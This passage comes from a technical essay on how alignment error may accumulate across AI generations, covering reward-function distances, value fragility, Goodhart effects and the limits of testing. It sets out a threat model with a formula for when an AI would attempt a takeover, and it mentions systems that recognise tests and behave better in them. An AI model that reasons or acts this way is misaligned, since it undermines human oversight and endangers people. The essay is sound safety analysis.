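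- **Redistributing reward among the results of an action.** If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 5 and 5 have the same average as rewards of 10 and 0. Rewards for moves that can never happen may change freely.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) removes these differences before measuring distance. It first replaces each reward function with a standard representative of all the functions that differ from it only by moving or redistributing reward. It then divides each representative by its length to remove differences of scale, and measures the distance between the two results. A reward function under which all policies are equally good becomes zero in the first step and stays zero.

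STARC is a family of distances, because each operation leaves some choices open. The representative could be the function with the smallest length. Another option, Value-Adjusted Levelling, scores each action by how much better or worse it is, on average, than following some fixed policy from the same state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use the smallest-length representative and halve the straight-line distance at the end:

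d(R, R′) = ½ × length of (s(R) − s(R′))

Here s(R) is the reward function R after standardising and rescaling. Halving puts the result on a scale from 0, for identical rankings, to 1, for opposite ones. Because both standardised functions have length 1, the distance depends only on the angle between them. An angle of 60° gives a distance of 0.5, and a right angle gives 0.71.

### A calculation by hand

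Suppose people value outcomes A, B and C at 10, 5 and 0, while an AI values them at 100, 80 and 0. The agent makes one choice and then everything stops, so there is no later reward to move. If the fixed policy in Value-Adjusted Levelling is to choose at random, standardising each set of values means subtracting its average.

| Operation | People's values (A, B, C) | AI's values (A, B, C) |
| --- | --- | --- |
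| Start | 10, 5, 0 | 100, 80, 0 |
| Subtract the average | 5, 0, −5 | 40, 20, −60 |
| Find the length | 7.07 | 74.83 |
| Divide by the length | 0.707, 0, −0.707 | 0.535, 0.267, −0.802 |

The entries in the last row differ by 0.173, 0.267 and 0.095. The square root of the sum of the squared differences is 0.332, and the distance is half of that, or 0.17.

The distance is above zero even though people and the AI both prefer A to B and B to C, because a policy can choose at random and they disagree about gambles. An 80% chance of A with a 20% chance of C is worth 8 to people, much more than the 5 they get from B. The AI values both the gamble and B at 80, so it is indifferent between them.

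### What the theorems guarantee

People lose 3 of a possible 10 points from the swap, or 30%. The theorems of Skalse and colleagues cover losses of this kind as well as the regret defined earlier, which compares only the best policy for each reward function. That regret is zero in this example, because people and the AI would both choose A.

Suppose an AI moves from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because π₂ is at least as good by its own reward function. People lose V(π₁) − V(π₂). Divide this by the gap between the best and worst policies by people's standard, and call the largest such share, over all possible moves, the worst-case regret W. Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance d has positive constants L and U such that

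L × d ≤ W ≤ U × d.

The constants depend on the environment and on which STARC distance the modeller uses, but not on the two reward functions. The upper bound means that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss. The lower bound means that when the distance is large, there is always some move that the AI would accept and that causes people a large loss. The distance is provably zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies alike.

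Geometry gives a rough idea of why this works. Each policy makes every possible move between states with a certain frequency, and its total reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that move. A reward function therefore acts like a direction in the space of frequencies, and an agent tries to go as far as possible in that direction. If the angle between the AI's direction and people's is small, a step that raises the AI's reward can lower people's reward only slightly.

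A pseudometric is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so a direct route is never longer than a detour, but two different things can be at distance zero. If two pseudometrics d₁ and d₂ both bound worst-case regret W from above and below, with constants L₁, U₁ and L₂, U₂, then L₁d₁ ≤ W ≤ U₂d₂, so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Swapping the two shows that d₁ is at least L₂/U₁ times d₂, so the distance is unique up to constant factors.

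Any distance for which small values mean small worst-case losses, and large values mean large ones, is a STARC distance or agrees with one up to constant factors.

### What the constants do to a count of generations

Mathematicians often state results "up to constant factors," but a claim such as "the chain is safe for 50 generations" depends on those factors.

With only three outcomes to choose from, the bounds are simple enough to work out. For small distances, the worst-case regret W is between 1.73 and 2.31 times the distance d, depending on people's values. Suppose each generation moves 0.001 further in the same direction, and people will accept a worst-case regret of up to 10%. The upper bound guarantees that the chain stays within this limit through generation 43, and the lower bound guarantees that it has exceeded the limit by generation 58. Between those generations, the distance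 alone is not enough to determine whether the chain is still within the limit.

That gap is fairly narrow, but it may be much wider in larger environments. The theorems prove that the constants exist but don't give useful values for them. In the proof, U is calculated partly from 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for an agent with γ = 0.99, although Skalse and colleagues note that tighter values may be available for particular distances. If U were 100 and L were 1, the same chain would be guaranteed to stay within the limit for only one generation, and would be certain to breach it only after about 100.

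Switching from one valid distance to another can also change the number of safe generations. Suppose a modeller measures steps of 0.001 and sets the limit at 0.05, which gives 50 safe generations. A colleague repeats the work with a distance that is always between a third of the modeller's and three times it. The answer is still 50 if the step and the limit change by the same factor, but the factor can vary from one pair of reward functions to another. If the step triples to 0.003 and the limit falls to a third, about 0.017, the colleague gets 5 generations. If the step falls to a third and the limit triples, the colleague gets 450.

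### Two earlier distances

STARC had two predecessors, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), proposed by Adam Gleave and colleagues in 2020, and DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), proposed by Blake Wulfe and colleagues in 2022. Both standardise the two reward functions to remove differences that come only from moving reward in time, then calculate the correlation ρ between them over a chosen distribution of states and actions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect correlation and 1 for perfect opposition.

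EPIC ignores how the environment works, so it counts differences in reward that an agent will never encounter. Skalse and colleagues build a counterexample by taking a reward function and its negative, scaling both down, and adding to each the same large component that doesn't affect the ranking of policies, such as rewards for moves that never happen. The two resulting functions are almost perfectly correlated, so the EPIC distance between them is small, but an agent that maximises one gets the worst possible result under the other.

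EPIC does have an upper bound on regret, but it measures the loss against the size of the reward function rather than against the value an agent could gain or lose. In the counterexample, nearly all of the reward function's size comes from parts that don't affect that value.

DARD uses the environment's transition probabilities, but impossible moves can still affect it. Skalse and colleagues give an example in which two reward functions assign zero reward to every possible move, so all policies are equally good under both. The DARD distance between the two functions is still above zero because they differ on impossible moves.

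To compare the distances in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and four actions and measured regret for 49,152 pairs of reward functions:

| Distance | Uses the environment's transition probabilities | Bounds on worst-case regret | Correlation with measured regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPIC | No | Neither | 0.778 |
| DARD | Yes | None proved above, and none below in some environments | 0.782 |
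| STARC (Value-Adjusted Levelling) | Yes | Both | 0.856 |

STARC is clearly better, but a correlation of 0.856 still leaves about a quarter of the variation in regret unexplained. Some of this is expected, because the experiment compared only the best policies for each reward function, while the theorems cover any pair of policies. In the choice among A, B and C, for example, the distance is 0.17 but there is no regret between the best policies. The correlations also depended on how length was measured. Using the sum of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, and one alternative choice of lengths lowered the EPIC version's to 0.052.

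A second experiment raises a more worrying problem for adding up distances along a chain. Skalse and colleagues used sampling to estimate STARC distances, on a scale from 0 to 2, in Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous movement. They compared the original reward function with four others. The estimate was 0.90 for one with rewards moved in time, which should have been at distance 0. It was 1.26 for one with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random one and 1.71 for the exact opposite.

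The estimated distances are in the right order, which is enough for choosing the better of two reward functions. But an accumulation model adds up the sizes of the steps, and here a change that has no effect on behaviour is given a distance of nearly half the scale. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to the estimate summing absolute values, so that all noise adds to the distance.

### One environment at a time

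Even if a modeller could calculate STARC distances exactly, they would be difficult to use for chains, because each distance applies to one environment and a more capable system can reach states that its predecessors could not. Skalse and colleagues assume that every state is reachable and remove any that aren't.

Suppose people value four outcomes, A, B, C and D, at 10, 5, 0 and −15, and an AI values them at 10, 5, 0 and 25. They agree about A, B and C but disagree badly about D. As long as D is out of reach, it isn't part of the environment, so the distance between the two reward functions is zero. No test of the AI's choices among A, B and C could reveal the disagreement.

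Suppose a later generation inherits the AI's reward function unchanged but can also bring about D. People's values average 0, so subtracting the average leaves 10, 5, 0 and −15. The AI's values average 10, so subtracting the average leaves 0, −5, −10 and 15. Both lists have a length of 18.7, and they are 34.6 apart, so the distance is ½ × 34.6 / 18.7, or 0.93. The AI's reward is highest for the outcome that people value least, and the worst-case regret is 100%.

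The change need not be sudden. Suppose that an attempt at D sometimes fails, and that a failed attempt ends in C:

| Chance that an attempt at D succeeds | Value of an attempt to people | Value of an attempt to the AI | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | −0.15 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 10% | −1.5 | 2.5 | 0.19 |
| 50% | −7.5 | 12.5 | 0.76 |
| 100% | −15 | 25 | 0.93 |

The reward functions are the same in every row. If the rows were successive generations, a modeller who tracked the distance from people's values would see apparent drift, although only capability had changed. A modeller who compared each generation with its predecessor would find a distance of zero every time, and so a total of zero even when the true distance from people's values was 0.93. A modeller can use the triangle inequality to add up steps only if every step uses the same environment.

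This problem can also arise without new outcomes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that whenever two environments differ in their transition probabilities, however slightly, some pair of reward functions has distance 0 in one environment and the maximum distance, 1, in the other.

Their example is a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that tries to go right ends up directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 for each of these results. Another could give −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If each function gives the opposite rewards for the matching moves to the left, the two rank all policies alike. But if a later generation has better grip and always lands where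 it aims, the first function rewards it for going right and the second for going left.

A change in how far ahead an agent plans can have the same effect. Suppose an agent receives an extra reward of 990 for entering a state and loses 1,000 on the next step. With γ = 0.99, these cancel. With γ = 0.98, the penalty is discounted to 980, so the agent gains 10 by entering the state, which may be enough to change its plans.

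These worst-case results show that bad pairs of reward functions exist, not that a chain is likely to produce one, and the pairs in the grid and the detour are rather contrived. Some restrictions rule them out. For example, the trick with the slippery floor is impossible if rewards depend only on the state and the action, not on where the action leads. But a modeller would have to know that people's values and the AI's both have this form. The restriction would not help with D either, because that disagreement is about an option missing from the earlier environment.

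A better remedy is to measure every generation in one environment that includes everything the final generation will be able to do. The distance would then correctly be 0.93 from the start, because the misalignment was there all along. But this requires knowing what outcomes future systems could bring about and how much people value each one.

EPIC would avoid the need to choose an environment, but it would give up the bounds that made the distance useful. A stricter standard requires agreement on all gambles over all possible paths, whatever the environment. Skalse and Abate showed that two reward functions meet this standard only if they differ only by rescaling and moving reward in time. This result tests for perfect agreement but doesn't measure how bad an imperfect match would be.

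### Getting a reward function to measure

All of these calculations start with two known reward functions. Today's AI systems don't come with one that developers can read, so a modeller would probably have to infer it from behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. In their paper on misspecification, Skalse and Abate showed that if any of the standard inference methods assumes even slightly wrong transition probabilities, or a slightly wrong discount factor, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one. This is another worst-case result, but a modeller who wants to detect steps of 0.01 would need some reason to expect errors far smaller than 0.5.

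The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions. This may be a minor gap, since modellers can still estimate the distance in continuous environments such as Reacher, though the proofs don't apply there. The theorems cover only a single agent, which is probably a more serious gap. In a chain, generations train and check each other, so the results of one system's actions depend on what the others do. Skalse and colleagues name environments with several agents as an especially interesting extension.

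Finally, the agent's values have to take the form of a reward function. This is always trivially possible, because any behaviour is optimal for a function that rewards exactly that behaviour. But such a function only restates the behaviour, so it can't be used to predict what the agent would do once it could reach D.

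## Checking whether a small difference in values means a small loss

In a fixed environment, a small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case loss. Many arguments about AI risk rely on a claim that seems to contradict this. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different values tend to lead to very different outcomes under extreme optimisation, meaning a powerful search for whatever scores highest. If so, even a very small total error could mean losing everything.

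### The case that value is fragile

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the idea that a small difference in values can mean a large loss. He argues that a future not shaped by values inherited in detail from human ones "will contain almost nothing of worth", and imagines minds that lack only one component of human values. A mind without boredom finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. A mind that wants good feelings, but doesn't care what they are about, feels that it has helped a friend without helping anyone. A mind that places no value on conscious experience makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, although Yudkowsky was unsure whether this case is possible.

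Yudkowsky argues that most maximisers would explore only as long as exploring was useful, then spend the rest of their time on the best option they had found. He is responding to the objection that any intelligent mind would come to dislike repetition. Wanting novelty for its own sake is a quirk of human evolution.

Yudkowsky claimed only that several such losses would each be fatal, not that every small change would be. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith cites Katja Grace's objection that these are very specific kinds of "slightly different". Removing boredom altogether tells us little about a mind that values novelty 1% less than people do. But Yudkowsky has sometimes suggested more generally that if an exact specification of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes and somebody began to mutate it, the value of what the AI produced would fall rapidly.

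Carlsmith reconstructs a general argument for this. Two sets of values may agree well in familiar situations but diverge across the far larger space that a very powerful agent searches. The outcome that scores highest by the wrong values would then be no better by the right ones than an outcome picked at random. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, since it still needs an account of when and why the values diverge. It also seems to apply to people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition or simulated achievements, so on this argument they would be about as dangerous to Yudkowsky's values as a misaligned AI.

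The short note *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives two opposite extremes. Putting a minus sign in front of a description of values changes about one bit and produces the worst possible outcome. But if values have a smooth peak, a small change in the description moves the peak only slightly. Suppose people value a room's temperature at 100 minus the square of its distance in degrees from 20 °C. If an AI aims for 21 °C, they lose 1 point. The loss grows with the square of the distance, so if each generation raises the target by one degree, people lose 100 points by the tenth.

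These examples measure the size of a change in components, bytes, bits or degrees. Whether value is fragile depends on which changes count as small and on what kind of system acts on the altered values. A flawed description of values could be disastrous in a system that maximises it but fairly harmless in one that settles for a reasonably good option.

### A bound on the loss

For one sense of "small", there is a simple proof that value is not fragile. Let U(x) be the value of outcome x to people and U′(x) its value to an AI, on the same scale. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε on any outcome. People would choose x, the best outcome by their standard, but the AI chooses y, the best by its own. Then:

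1. U(y) ≥ U′(y) − ε, because the AI overrates y by at most ε.
2. U′(y) ≥ U′(x), because the AI chose y.
3. U′(x) ≥ U(x) − ε, because the AI underrates x by at most ε.

Together these give U(y) ≥ U(x) − 2ε, so people lose at most 2ε, however powerful the AI is. For example, suppose the best outcome is worth 100 and the AI's ratings are never wrong by more than 1. In the worst case, it rates both the best outcome and an outcome worth 98 at 99, and picks the one worth 98.

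The bound extends to a chain of generations. If each generation's values differ from its predecessor's by at most ε on every outcome, the values of generation n differ from people's by at most nε, and people lose at most 2nε when that generation acts on its values. On a scale from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.001, the loss after 50 generations is at most 10%. With ε = 0.01, the limit reaches 100% at generation 50, so from then on the bound can't rule out a total loss, though it doesn't show that one will happen.

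Unlike the constants in the STARC theorems, the 2 is known and doesn't depend on the environment. But the bound holds only if ε covers every outcome that the final generation could bring about. In the earlier example, the disagreement about outcome D alone (−15 against 25) raises ε to 40, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

The same proof shows that if people lose an amount L, the AI must have overrated the outcome it chose, or underrated the best one, by at least L/2. Value fragility therefore requires a large error about at least one outcome, and all of Yudkowsky's examples contain one. A mind without boredom may differ from people by a single component, but it gives a top score to endless repetition, which people rate as close to worthless. The difference is small to describe, but it causes a large error about the outcome that a powerful maximiser would seek out.

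*Bounding Goodhart's Law* makes a similar point about worlds in which only a few outcomes have any value. An AI that misjudges how valuable those outcomes are does little harm, but one that assigns high value to the wrong outcomes can lose nearly all of that value. The post also calls bounds that hold everywhere very unrealistic, which is fair because one narrow mistake is enough to make ε large.

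### What happens when an objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved the best-known theorem about objectives with missing components. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The AI's objective includes only some of these attributes.

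If the AI settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. The reason is that the AI can always cut an unmentioned attribute a little further and spend the resources on one that it counts. This is not necessarily terrible, because the minimum may be tolerable. For the loss to be as large as anyone cares to name, the model needs two more conditions:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, the feasible states that are at least as good as any given level form a closed and bounded set.)
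- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. People value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can total at most 100. The best state gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. A system that gives equal weight to revenue and engagement quality and ignores the rest ends with 7.07 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. The 29% loss is serious, but it is limited because pushing an attribute below zero frees no further resources.

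A small change to the resource limit removes that protection. Suppose there are only two attributes, revenue a and well-being b, and 2^a + 2^b can be at most 8. People value a + b, so the best state is a = b = 2. The AI's objective is a + 2, which equals a + b as long as well-being stays at 2.

| Lowest possible well-being | Revenue the AI reaches | Total value to people | AI's error about the final state |
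| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2 |
| −5 | 2.99 | −2.01 | 7 |
| −20 | 3.00 | −17.00 | 22 |

Revenue can never exceed 3, but well-being can fall to its floor. The loss depends mostly on how bad the neglected attribute can get. The size of the omission doesn't determine it, because the objective is the same in every row.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found ways to avoid the loss. If the AI doesn't change the attributes its objective leaves out, the objective stays accurate. People can also revise the objective at regular intervals. This guarantees improvement, up to a point, if each revision covers the attributes people currently care most about, and if the AI wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the pace of revisions. If the AI might waste resources, the safest choice in the model is to switch it off immediately.

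### Objectives that are right almost everywhere

In one model from *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), the AI values every attribute that people value but may trade them off differently. A restaurant's AI, for example, might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If there is a limit to how much of each is possible, every combination on the frontier, where more of one means less of the other, is the best choice for some such AI. That includes serving as many meals as possible with no customer satisfaction. Such an AI won't waste resources, but it could aim for a point on the frontier that people consider dreadful.

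In another of their models, training makes the AI agree with people about a large share of possible states. They call an AI's values catastrophic if value to people falls to the lowest possible level as the AI's power grows without limit. Their example is a railway junction with two switches, which give four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. The AI agrees about the first three but values the fourth at 1.0, so a sufficiently powerful version will cause a crash.

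That AI is right about 75% of the settings. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and an AI could be right about 99.9% of them and still prefer a crash. People are safer if they consider many states perfect, because to prefer a bad state, the AI would have to be wrong about all the perfect ones as well as the bad one. In a continuous world, no level of agreement short of 100% is enough. However strict the test, Cross and colleagues can construct values that pass it but have a narrow spike at the worst state.

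A limit on the size of the largest error therefore limits the loss, but a limit on the frequency of errors does not. "99% aligned" usually sounds like a claim about frequency.

Cross and colleagues stress that they proved only that catastrophic values exist, not that training is likely to produce them, and they describe the spike as not particularly natural. To estimate the probability of such values, they would need to know which values training tends to produce. Assuming that it favours simple ones isn't enough, because changing the formal language used to measure simplicity can make the probability almost anything.

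### When more optimisation starts to hurt

Goodhart's law is often stated as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often this happens in small simulated environments such as grids and branching trees. For each environment they generated a true reward function and a series of substitutes, or proxies, at increasing distances from it. They then optimised each proxy more and more strongly and measured the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell.

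Their explanation builds on the geometric picture behind STARC, in which a reward function is a direction and each policy is a point. The possible policies fill a region with flat walls. At first the agent moves in the proxy's direction, and the true reward rises as long as the true reward's direction is less than 90° away. When the agent reaches a wall, it turns and slides along it. The proxy reward keeps rising, but the true reward starts to fall if the wall leads away from the true reward's direction. Further optimisation makes this more likely, because the path turns further from the proxy's direction at each new wall.

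This suggests stopping once the path has turned by 90° − θ, because if the true direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's, the true reward must rise at least until then. In a chain where each generation adds 1° of error in the same direction, the permitted turn shrinks from 89° after one generation to 40° after 50, so later generations have to stop sooner. The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires a reliable upper limit on θ.

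*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about very capable agents. In its model, random behaviour is fairly safe because causing a disaster takes skill. An agent that fully understands its environment and maximises a fixed objective about outcomes does worse than random behaviour unless the objective contains a lot of information about what people want. This result assumes that almost all outcomes are close to worthless and that learning the value of one gives no information about the others. An extended version lets the agent generalise within known groups of outcomes but not between them.

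The amount of information required depends on the inputs. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, pursuing an unrelated objective gives a baseline of 0.01, and a capable agent has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to reach any particular outcome. The formula then gives a minimum of 2.3 million bits, which is less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes, but acceptable outcomes would have to be vastly rarer than in this example for the requirement to be that large.

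The same paper also proves a more encouraging result, called Goldilocks' Law. Even an objective with very little information can lead to better results than random behaviour if people limit how hard the agent optimises it. An accumulation model that tracks only the error in each generation's values therefore omits how hard the system optimises, which can make the same error harmless or disastrous.

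### Sudden losses from gradual changes

Accumulation models tend to suggest that losses build up gradually. But even when values change at a steady rate, the resulting choices can change all at once. Cross and colleagues compare people who value 2a + b with an AI that values a + 2b, where a and b are two attributes. Suppose a chain gets from one to the other over five generations by shifting 0.2 of the weight each time. The table shows the loss if the possible combinations have a curved frontier (a² + b² is at most 1) or a straight one (a + b is at most 1):

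| Generation | AI's weights on a and b | Loss, curved frontier | Loss, straight frontier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0 and 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.8 and 1.2 | 0.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 1.6 and 1.4 | 3.2% | 0% |
| 3 | 1.4 and 1.6 | 7.4% | 50% |
| 4 | 1.2 and 1.8 | 13.2% | 50% |
| 5 | 1.0 and 2.0 | 20.0% | 50% |

With a straight frontier, the AI puts everything into whichever attribute has the larger weight. People lose nothing for two generations, then lose half of the value. Karwowski and colleagues saw the same kind of switch in a tiny environment, where the best policy jumped from one corner of the region to another once the angle between the rewards passed a critical size. The loss in the table is still within the 2nε bound. By generation 3 the AI's largest error is 0.6, so people could lose up to 1.2 points, and they lose 1. Someone watching only the AI's choices would have had no warning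 of this loss, though measuring the weights would have shown it coming.

A sudden loss can also come from a change in the situation while the AI's values stay the same. Carlsmith's account of when an AI would try to seize power has five factors: how satisfied it would be without a takeover, how much it would value having taken over, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad a failed attempt would be. Leaving aside its dislike of the means, let N be the value to the AI of the best peaceful option, S the value of success, F the value of failure and p the chance of success. The AI prefers to make the attempt if

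pS + (1 − p)F > N, or equivalently p > (N − F) / (S − F).

With S = 100, F = 0 and N = 90, the threshold is a 90% chance of success. If p is 85% for one generation and 95% for the next, the first cooperates and the second attempts a takeover, even though their values are identical. Drifting values can also move the threshold. If N falls to 50, a 50% chance is enough.

This doesn't contradict the 2ε bound either. People presumably rate an AI takeover far below 100, so the AI's values contain a large error about that outcome in both generations. The error doesn't affect the AI's choice until a takeover is likely enough to succeed.

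### What fragility implies about takeover

Carlsmith argues that value fragility matters most for what an AI would do with the world after taking over, and much less for whether it would try. If takeover is extremely easy, an AI might attempt it just to get the last 1% of what it wants, even if a future run by people would give it the other 99%. An AI with excellent values might do the same, unless those values include an objection to taking over.

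Fragility matters more to the decision when takeover is difficult. If people would find the AI's ideal future worthless, the AI may find theirs worthless too. That would make N low, so even a modest chance of success could make a takeover attempt worth the risk. Carlsmith notes that people could raise N by credibly committing to share power, especially with an AI that needs few resources to get most of what it wants. An AI that cared even a little about how things went by people's standards might also leave room for what they value.

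Fragility also doesn't apply to some pairs of values. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be happy with a world run by an agent that wants as many as possible, but not the other way round. Carlsmith finds it much harder to judge an AI with slightly distorted ideas of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, because it is unclear how much optimisation it would take for that AI's actions to diverge badly from those of an AI with the right ideas.

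*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that people will soon deploy many misaligned AI agents from the claim that such agents would probably pursue some of their values far enough to disempower humanity. If "misaligned" covers any mismatch with what people want, some misalignment in AI agents would not be surprising, and an accumulation model could support that conclusion. To argue that the last generation would try to disempower humanity, a modeller would also need to estimate how content its agents would be with remaining peaceful and how likely an attempt would be to succeed.

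## Checking for errors that show only in rare situations

Developers usually estimate a system's alignment error by testing it on a sample of situations and averaging the results. The average error can be close to zero even if the system fails completely in a situation that rarely comes up in the tests. In a chain, each generation may do different work from the one before, so a situation that was rare in testing could become routine.

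### Low test error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in reward learning. Developers train a reward model to predict how people would score an agent's behaviour, then train the agent to get high scores from that model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, works this way. The reward model may be accurate on its training data, but the agent's training favours whatever behaviour scores highest, which could be behaviour that the data barely covered.

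The theorems use four quantities:

- **D** is the data distribution, meaning how often each combination of a state and an action occurs in the reward model's data.
- **ε** is the largest average error allowed on that data, as a share of the gap between the highest and lowest true rewards.
- **L** is the regret limit, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.
- **λ** is the strength of any penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before this training.

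Fluri and colleagues call D safe, for a given ε and L, if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L, so a single counterexample makes D unsafe.

They proved that any D that includes every combination at least occasionally is safe if ε is small enough. Lukas Fluri's own summary of the paper gives a sufficient size for the case with no penalty:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of total reward / range of reward per step) × (probability of the rarest combination) × L

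The range of total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the range per step, so even in the best case, this formula requires ε to be below 0.71 times the rarest probability times L. If the rarest combination makes up 1 in 100,000 of the data and people accept a regret of up to 10%, the average error must be below 0.00007% of the reward range. A chatbot has far more than 100,000 possible answers, and most of them are far rarer than 1 in 100,000.

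The second half of the result fixes ε in advance. D is then unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and its actions make up less than ε of the data. Suppose an agent makes a single choice, and a harmful action worth 0 on a scale from 0 to 1 makes up 1 in 100,000 of the data. If the reward model gives that action a score of 2 and gets everything else right, its average error is only 0.002%. But the agent will choose the harmful action every time, so its regret will be 100%.

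The two halves are consistent because the first starts from a particular D and the second from a particular ε. Developers can in principle find an ε strict enough for a given D, but for any given ε, some distributions have gaps that it is too loose to cover. Sometimes every distribution has such a gap. If ε is 1% and there are 100 bad policies that never do the same thing in the same state, at least one of them must account for 1% or less of the data, however developers collect it. Fluri's example is a chatbot that could give harmful answers in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, so developers can't collect enough examples of every style.

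A penalty for moving away from the reference policy doesn't solve the problem. With the penalty, a small enough ε guarantees only that the new policy has less regret than the reference policy, if the reference policy could be improved. Unsafe data distributions still exist for any fixed ε. In RLHF, the data are unsafe if every prompt has a bad answer that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. Fluri and colleagues expect this to be true of real language models.

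The usual RLHF penalty gives weak protection because it grows slowly as answers become rarer. The penalty for always giving an answer that had probability p is λ × ln(1/p), which is 11.5λ for a probability of 1 in 100,000 and 16.1λ for 1 in 10 million. The second answer is 100 times rarer, so an equally large error about it adds 100 times less to the average error, but the penalty for giving it is only 40% higher.

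These are worst cases, like the catastrophic values that Cross and colleagues constructed. The theorems don't estimate how likely training is to produce a bad reward model, and Fluri notes that deep learning often does much better than its worst case. Fluri calls the results weak evidence that current alignment techniques aren't ready for high-stakes use.

### A fault in one situation in 100,000

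In reward learning, the agent causes the distribution shift by seeking out high scores. In a chain of AI generations, the shift could also come from an ordinary change in the tasks a model is given.

Suppose a generation behaves perfectly except in one kind of situation, where it always fails and loses everything at stake in that task. The situation comes up once in 100,000 tasks, so the average loss is 0.001%. Testers run 10,000 randomly chosen tasks. The probability that at least one of them reveals the fault is

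1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 = 9.5%.

The tests therefore find no failures more than nine times out of ten. The next generation inherits the same values but does different work, and meets the situation in 10% of its tasks. Its average loss is 10%, and it fails 10,000 times as often. This situation was in the test distribution all along, unlike outcome D in the earlier case, which was out of reach and so could not appear in any test.

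Averages can also rank two systems in the wrong order. A second system might have a small fault everywhere that loses 0.1% of the value of every task. In testing, its average loss would be 100 times that of the first system. After the change of work, it would still lose 0.1%, while the first would lose 10%.

Testing every generation helps if the tests are new each time. Suppose ten generations inherit the fault and each is tested on 10,000 new random tasks before the work changes. The chance of finding the fault rises to 63%. If developers reuse the same 10,000 tasks, the chance stays at 9.5%, because tasks that didn't reveal the fault in the first generation won't reveal it in later ones.

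### What a clean test result shows

Testers who see no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. A system that fails each test with probability p passes all N independent tests with probability (1 − p)^N, which equals 5% when p is approximately 3/N. A higher failure rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/N.

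Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications. They credit it to Hanley and state it for N above 30. With 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300. The fault in the example is 30 times rarer, so testers would need 300,000 clean tests to lower the limit to 1 in 100,000.

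The 3/N limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, not a best estimate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5N) as an estimate, which is 1 in 25,000 after 10,000 clean tests. They also warn that combining several 3/N limits compounds their pessimism, which is an easy mistake to make with a chain of generations. If 50 generations each pass 10,000 tests, adding their limits of 0.03% gives 1.5%. But the chance that all 500,000 tests are clean depends almost entirely on the sum of the 50 failure rates, so the rule applies directly to that sum and limits it to 0.03%.

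Several things can make the rule inapplicable:

- **A failure occurs.** After one failure in N tests, the limit rises to about 4.7/N.
- **The tests aren't independent.** Ten thousand rewordings of 100 questions may reveal little more than the 100 questions would.
- **The grader misses failures,** or the system recognises tests and behaves better in them.
- **The system changes.** A clean record for one generation is not a clean record for its successor.
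- **The work changes.** In the example, the next generation fails more than 300 times as often as the 0.03% limit, even though the limit was correct for the work that the tests represented.

A clean result is also weak evidence about very low failure rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 520 prompts without a harmful response are good evidence against a harm rate of 1%. But a system with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 is 0.77 times as likely to pass all 520 as a system with half that rate, so the test barely distinguishes between them.

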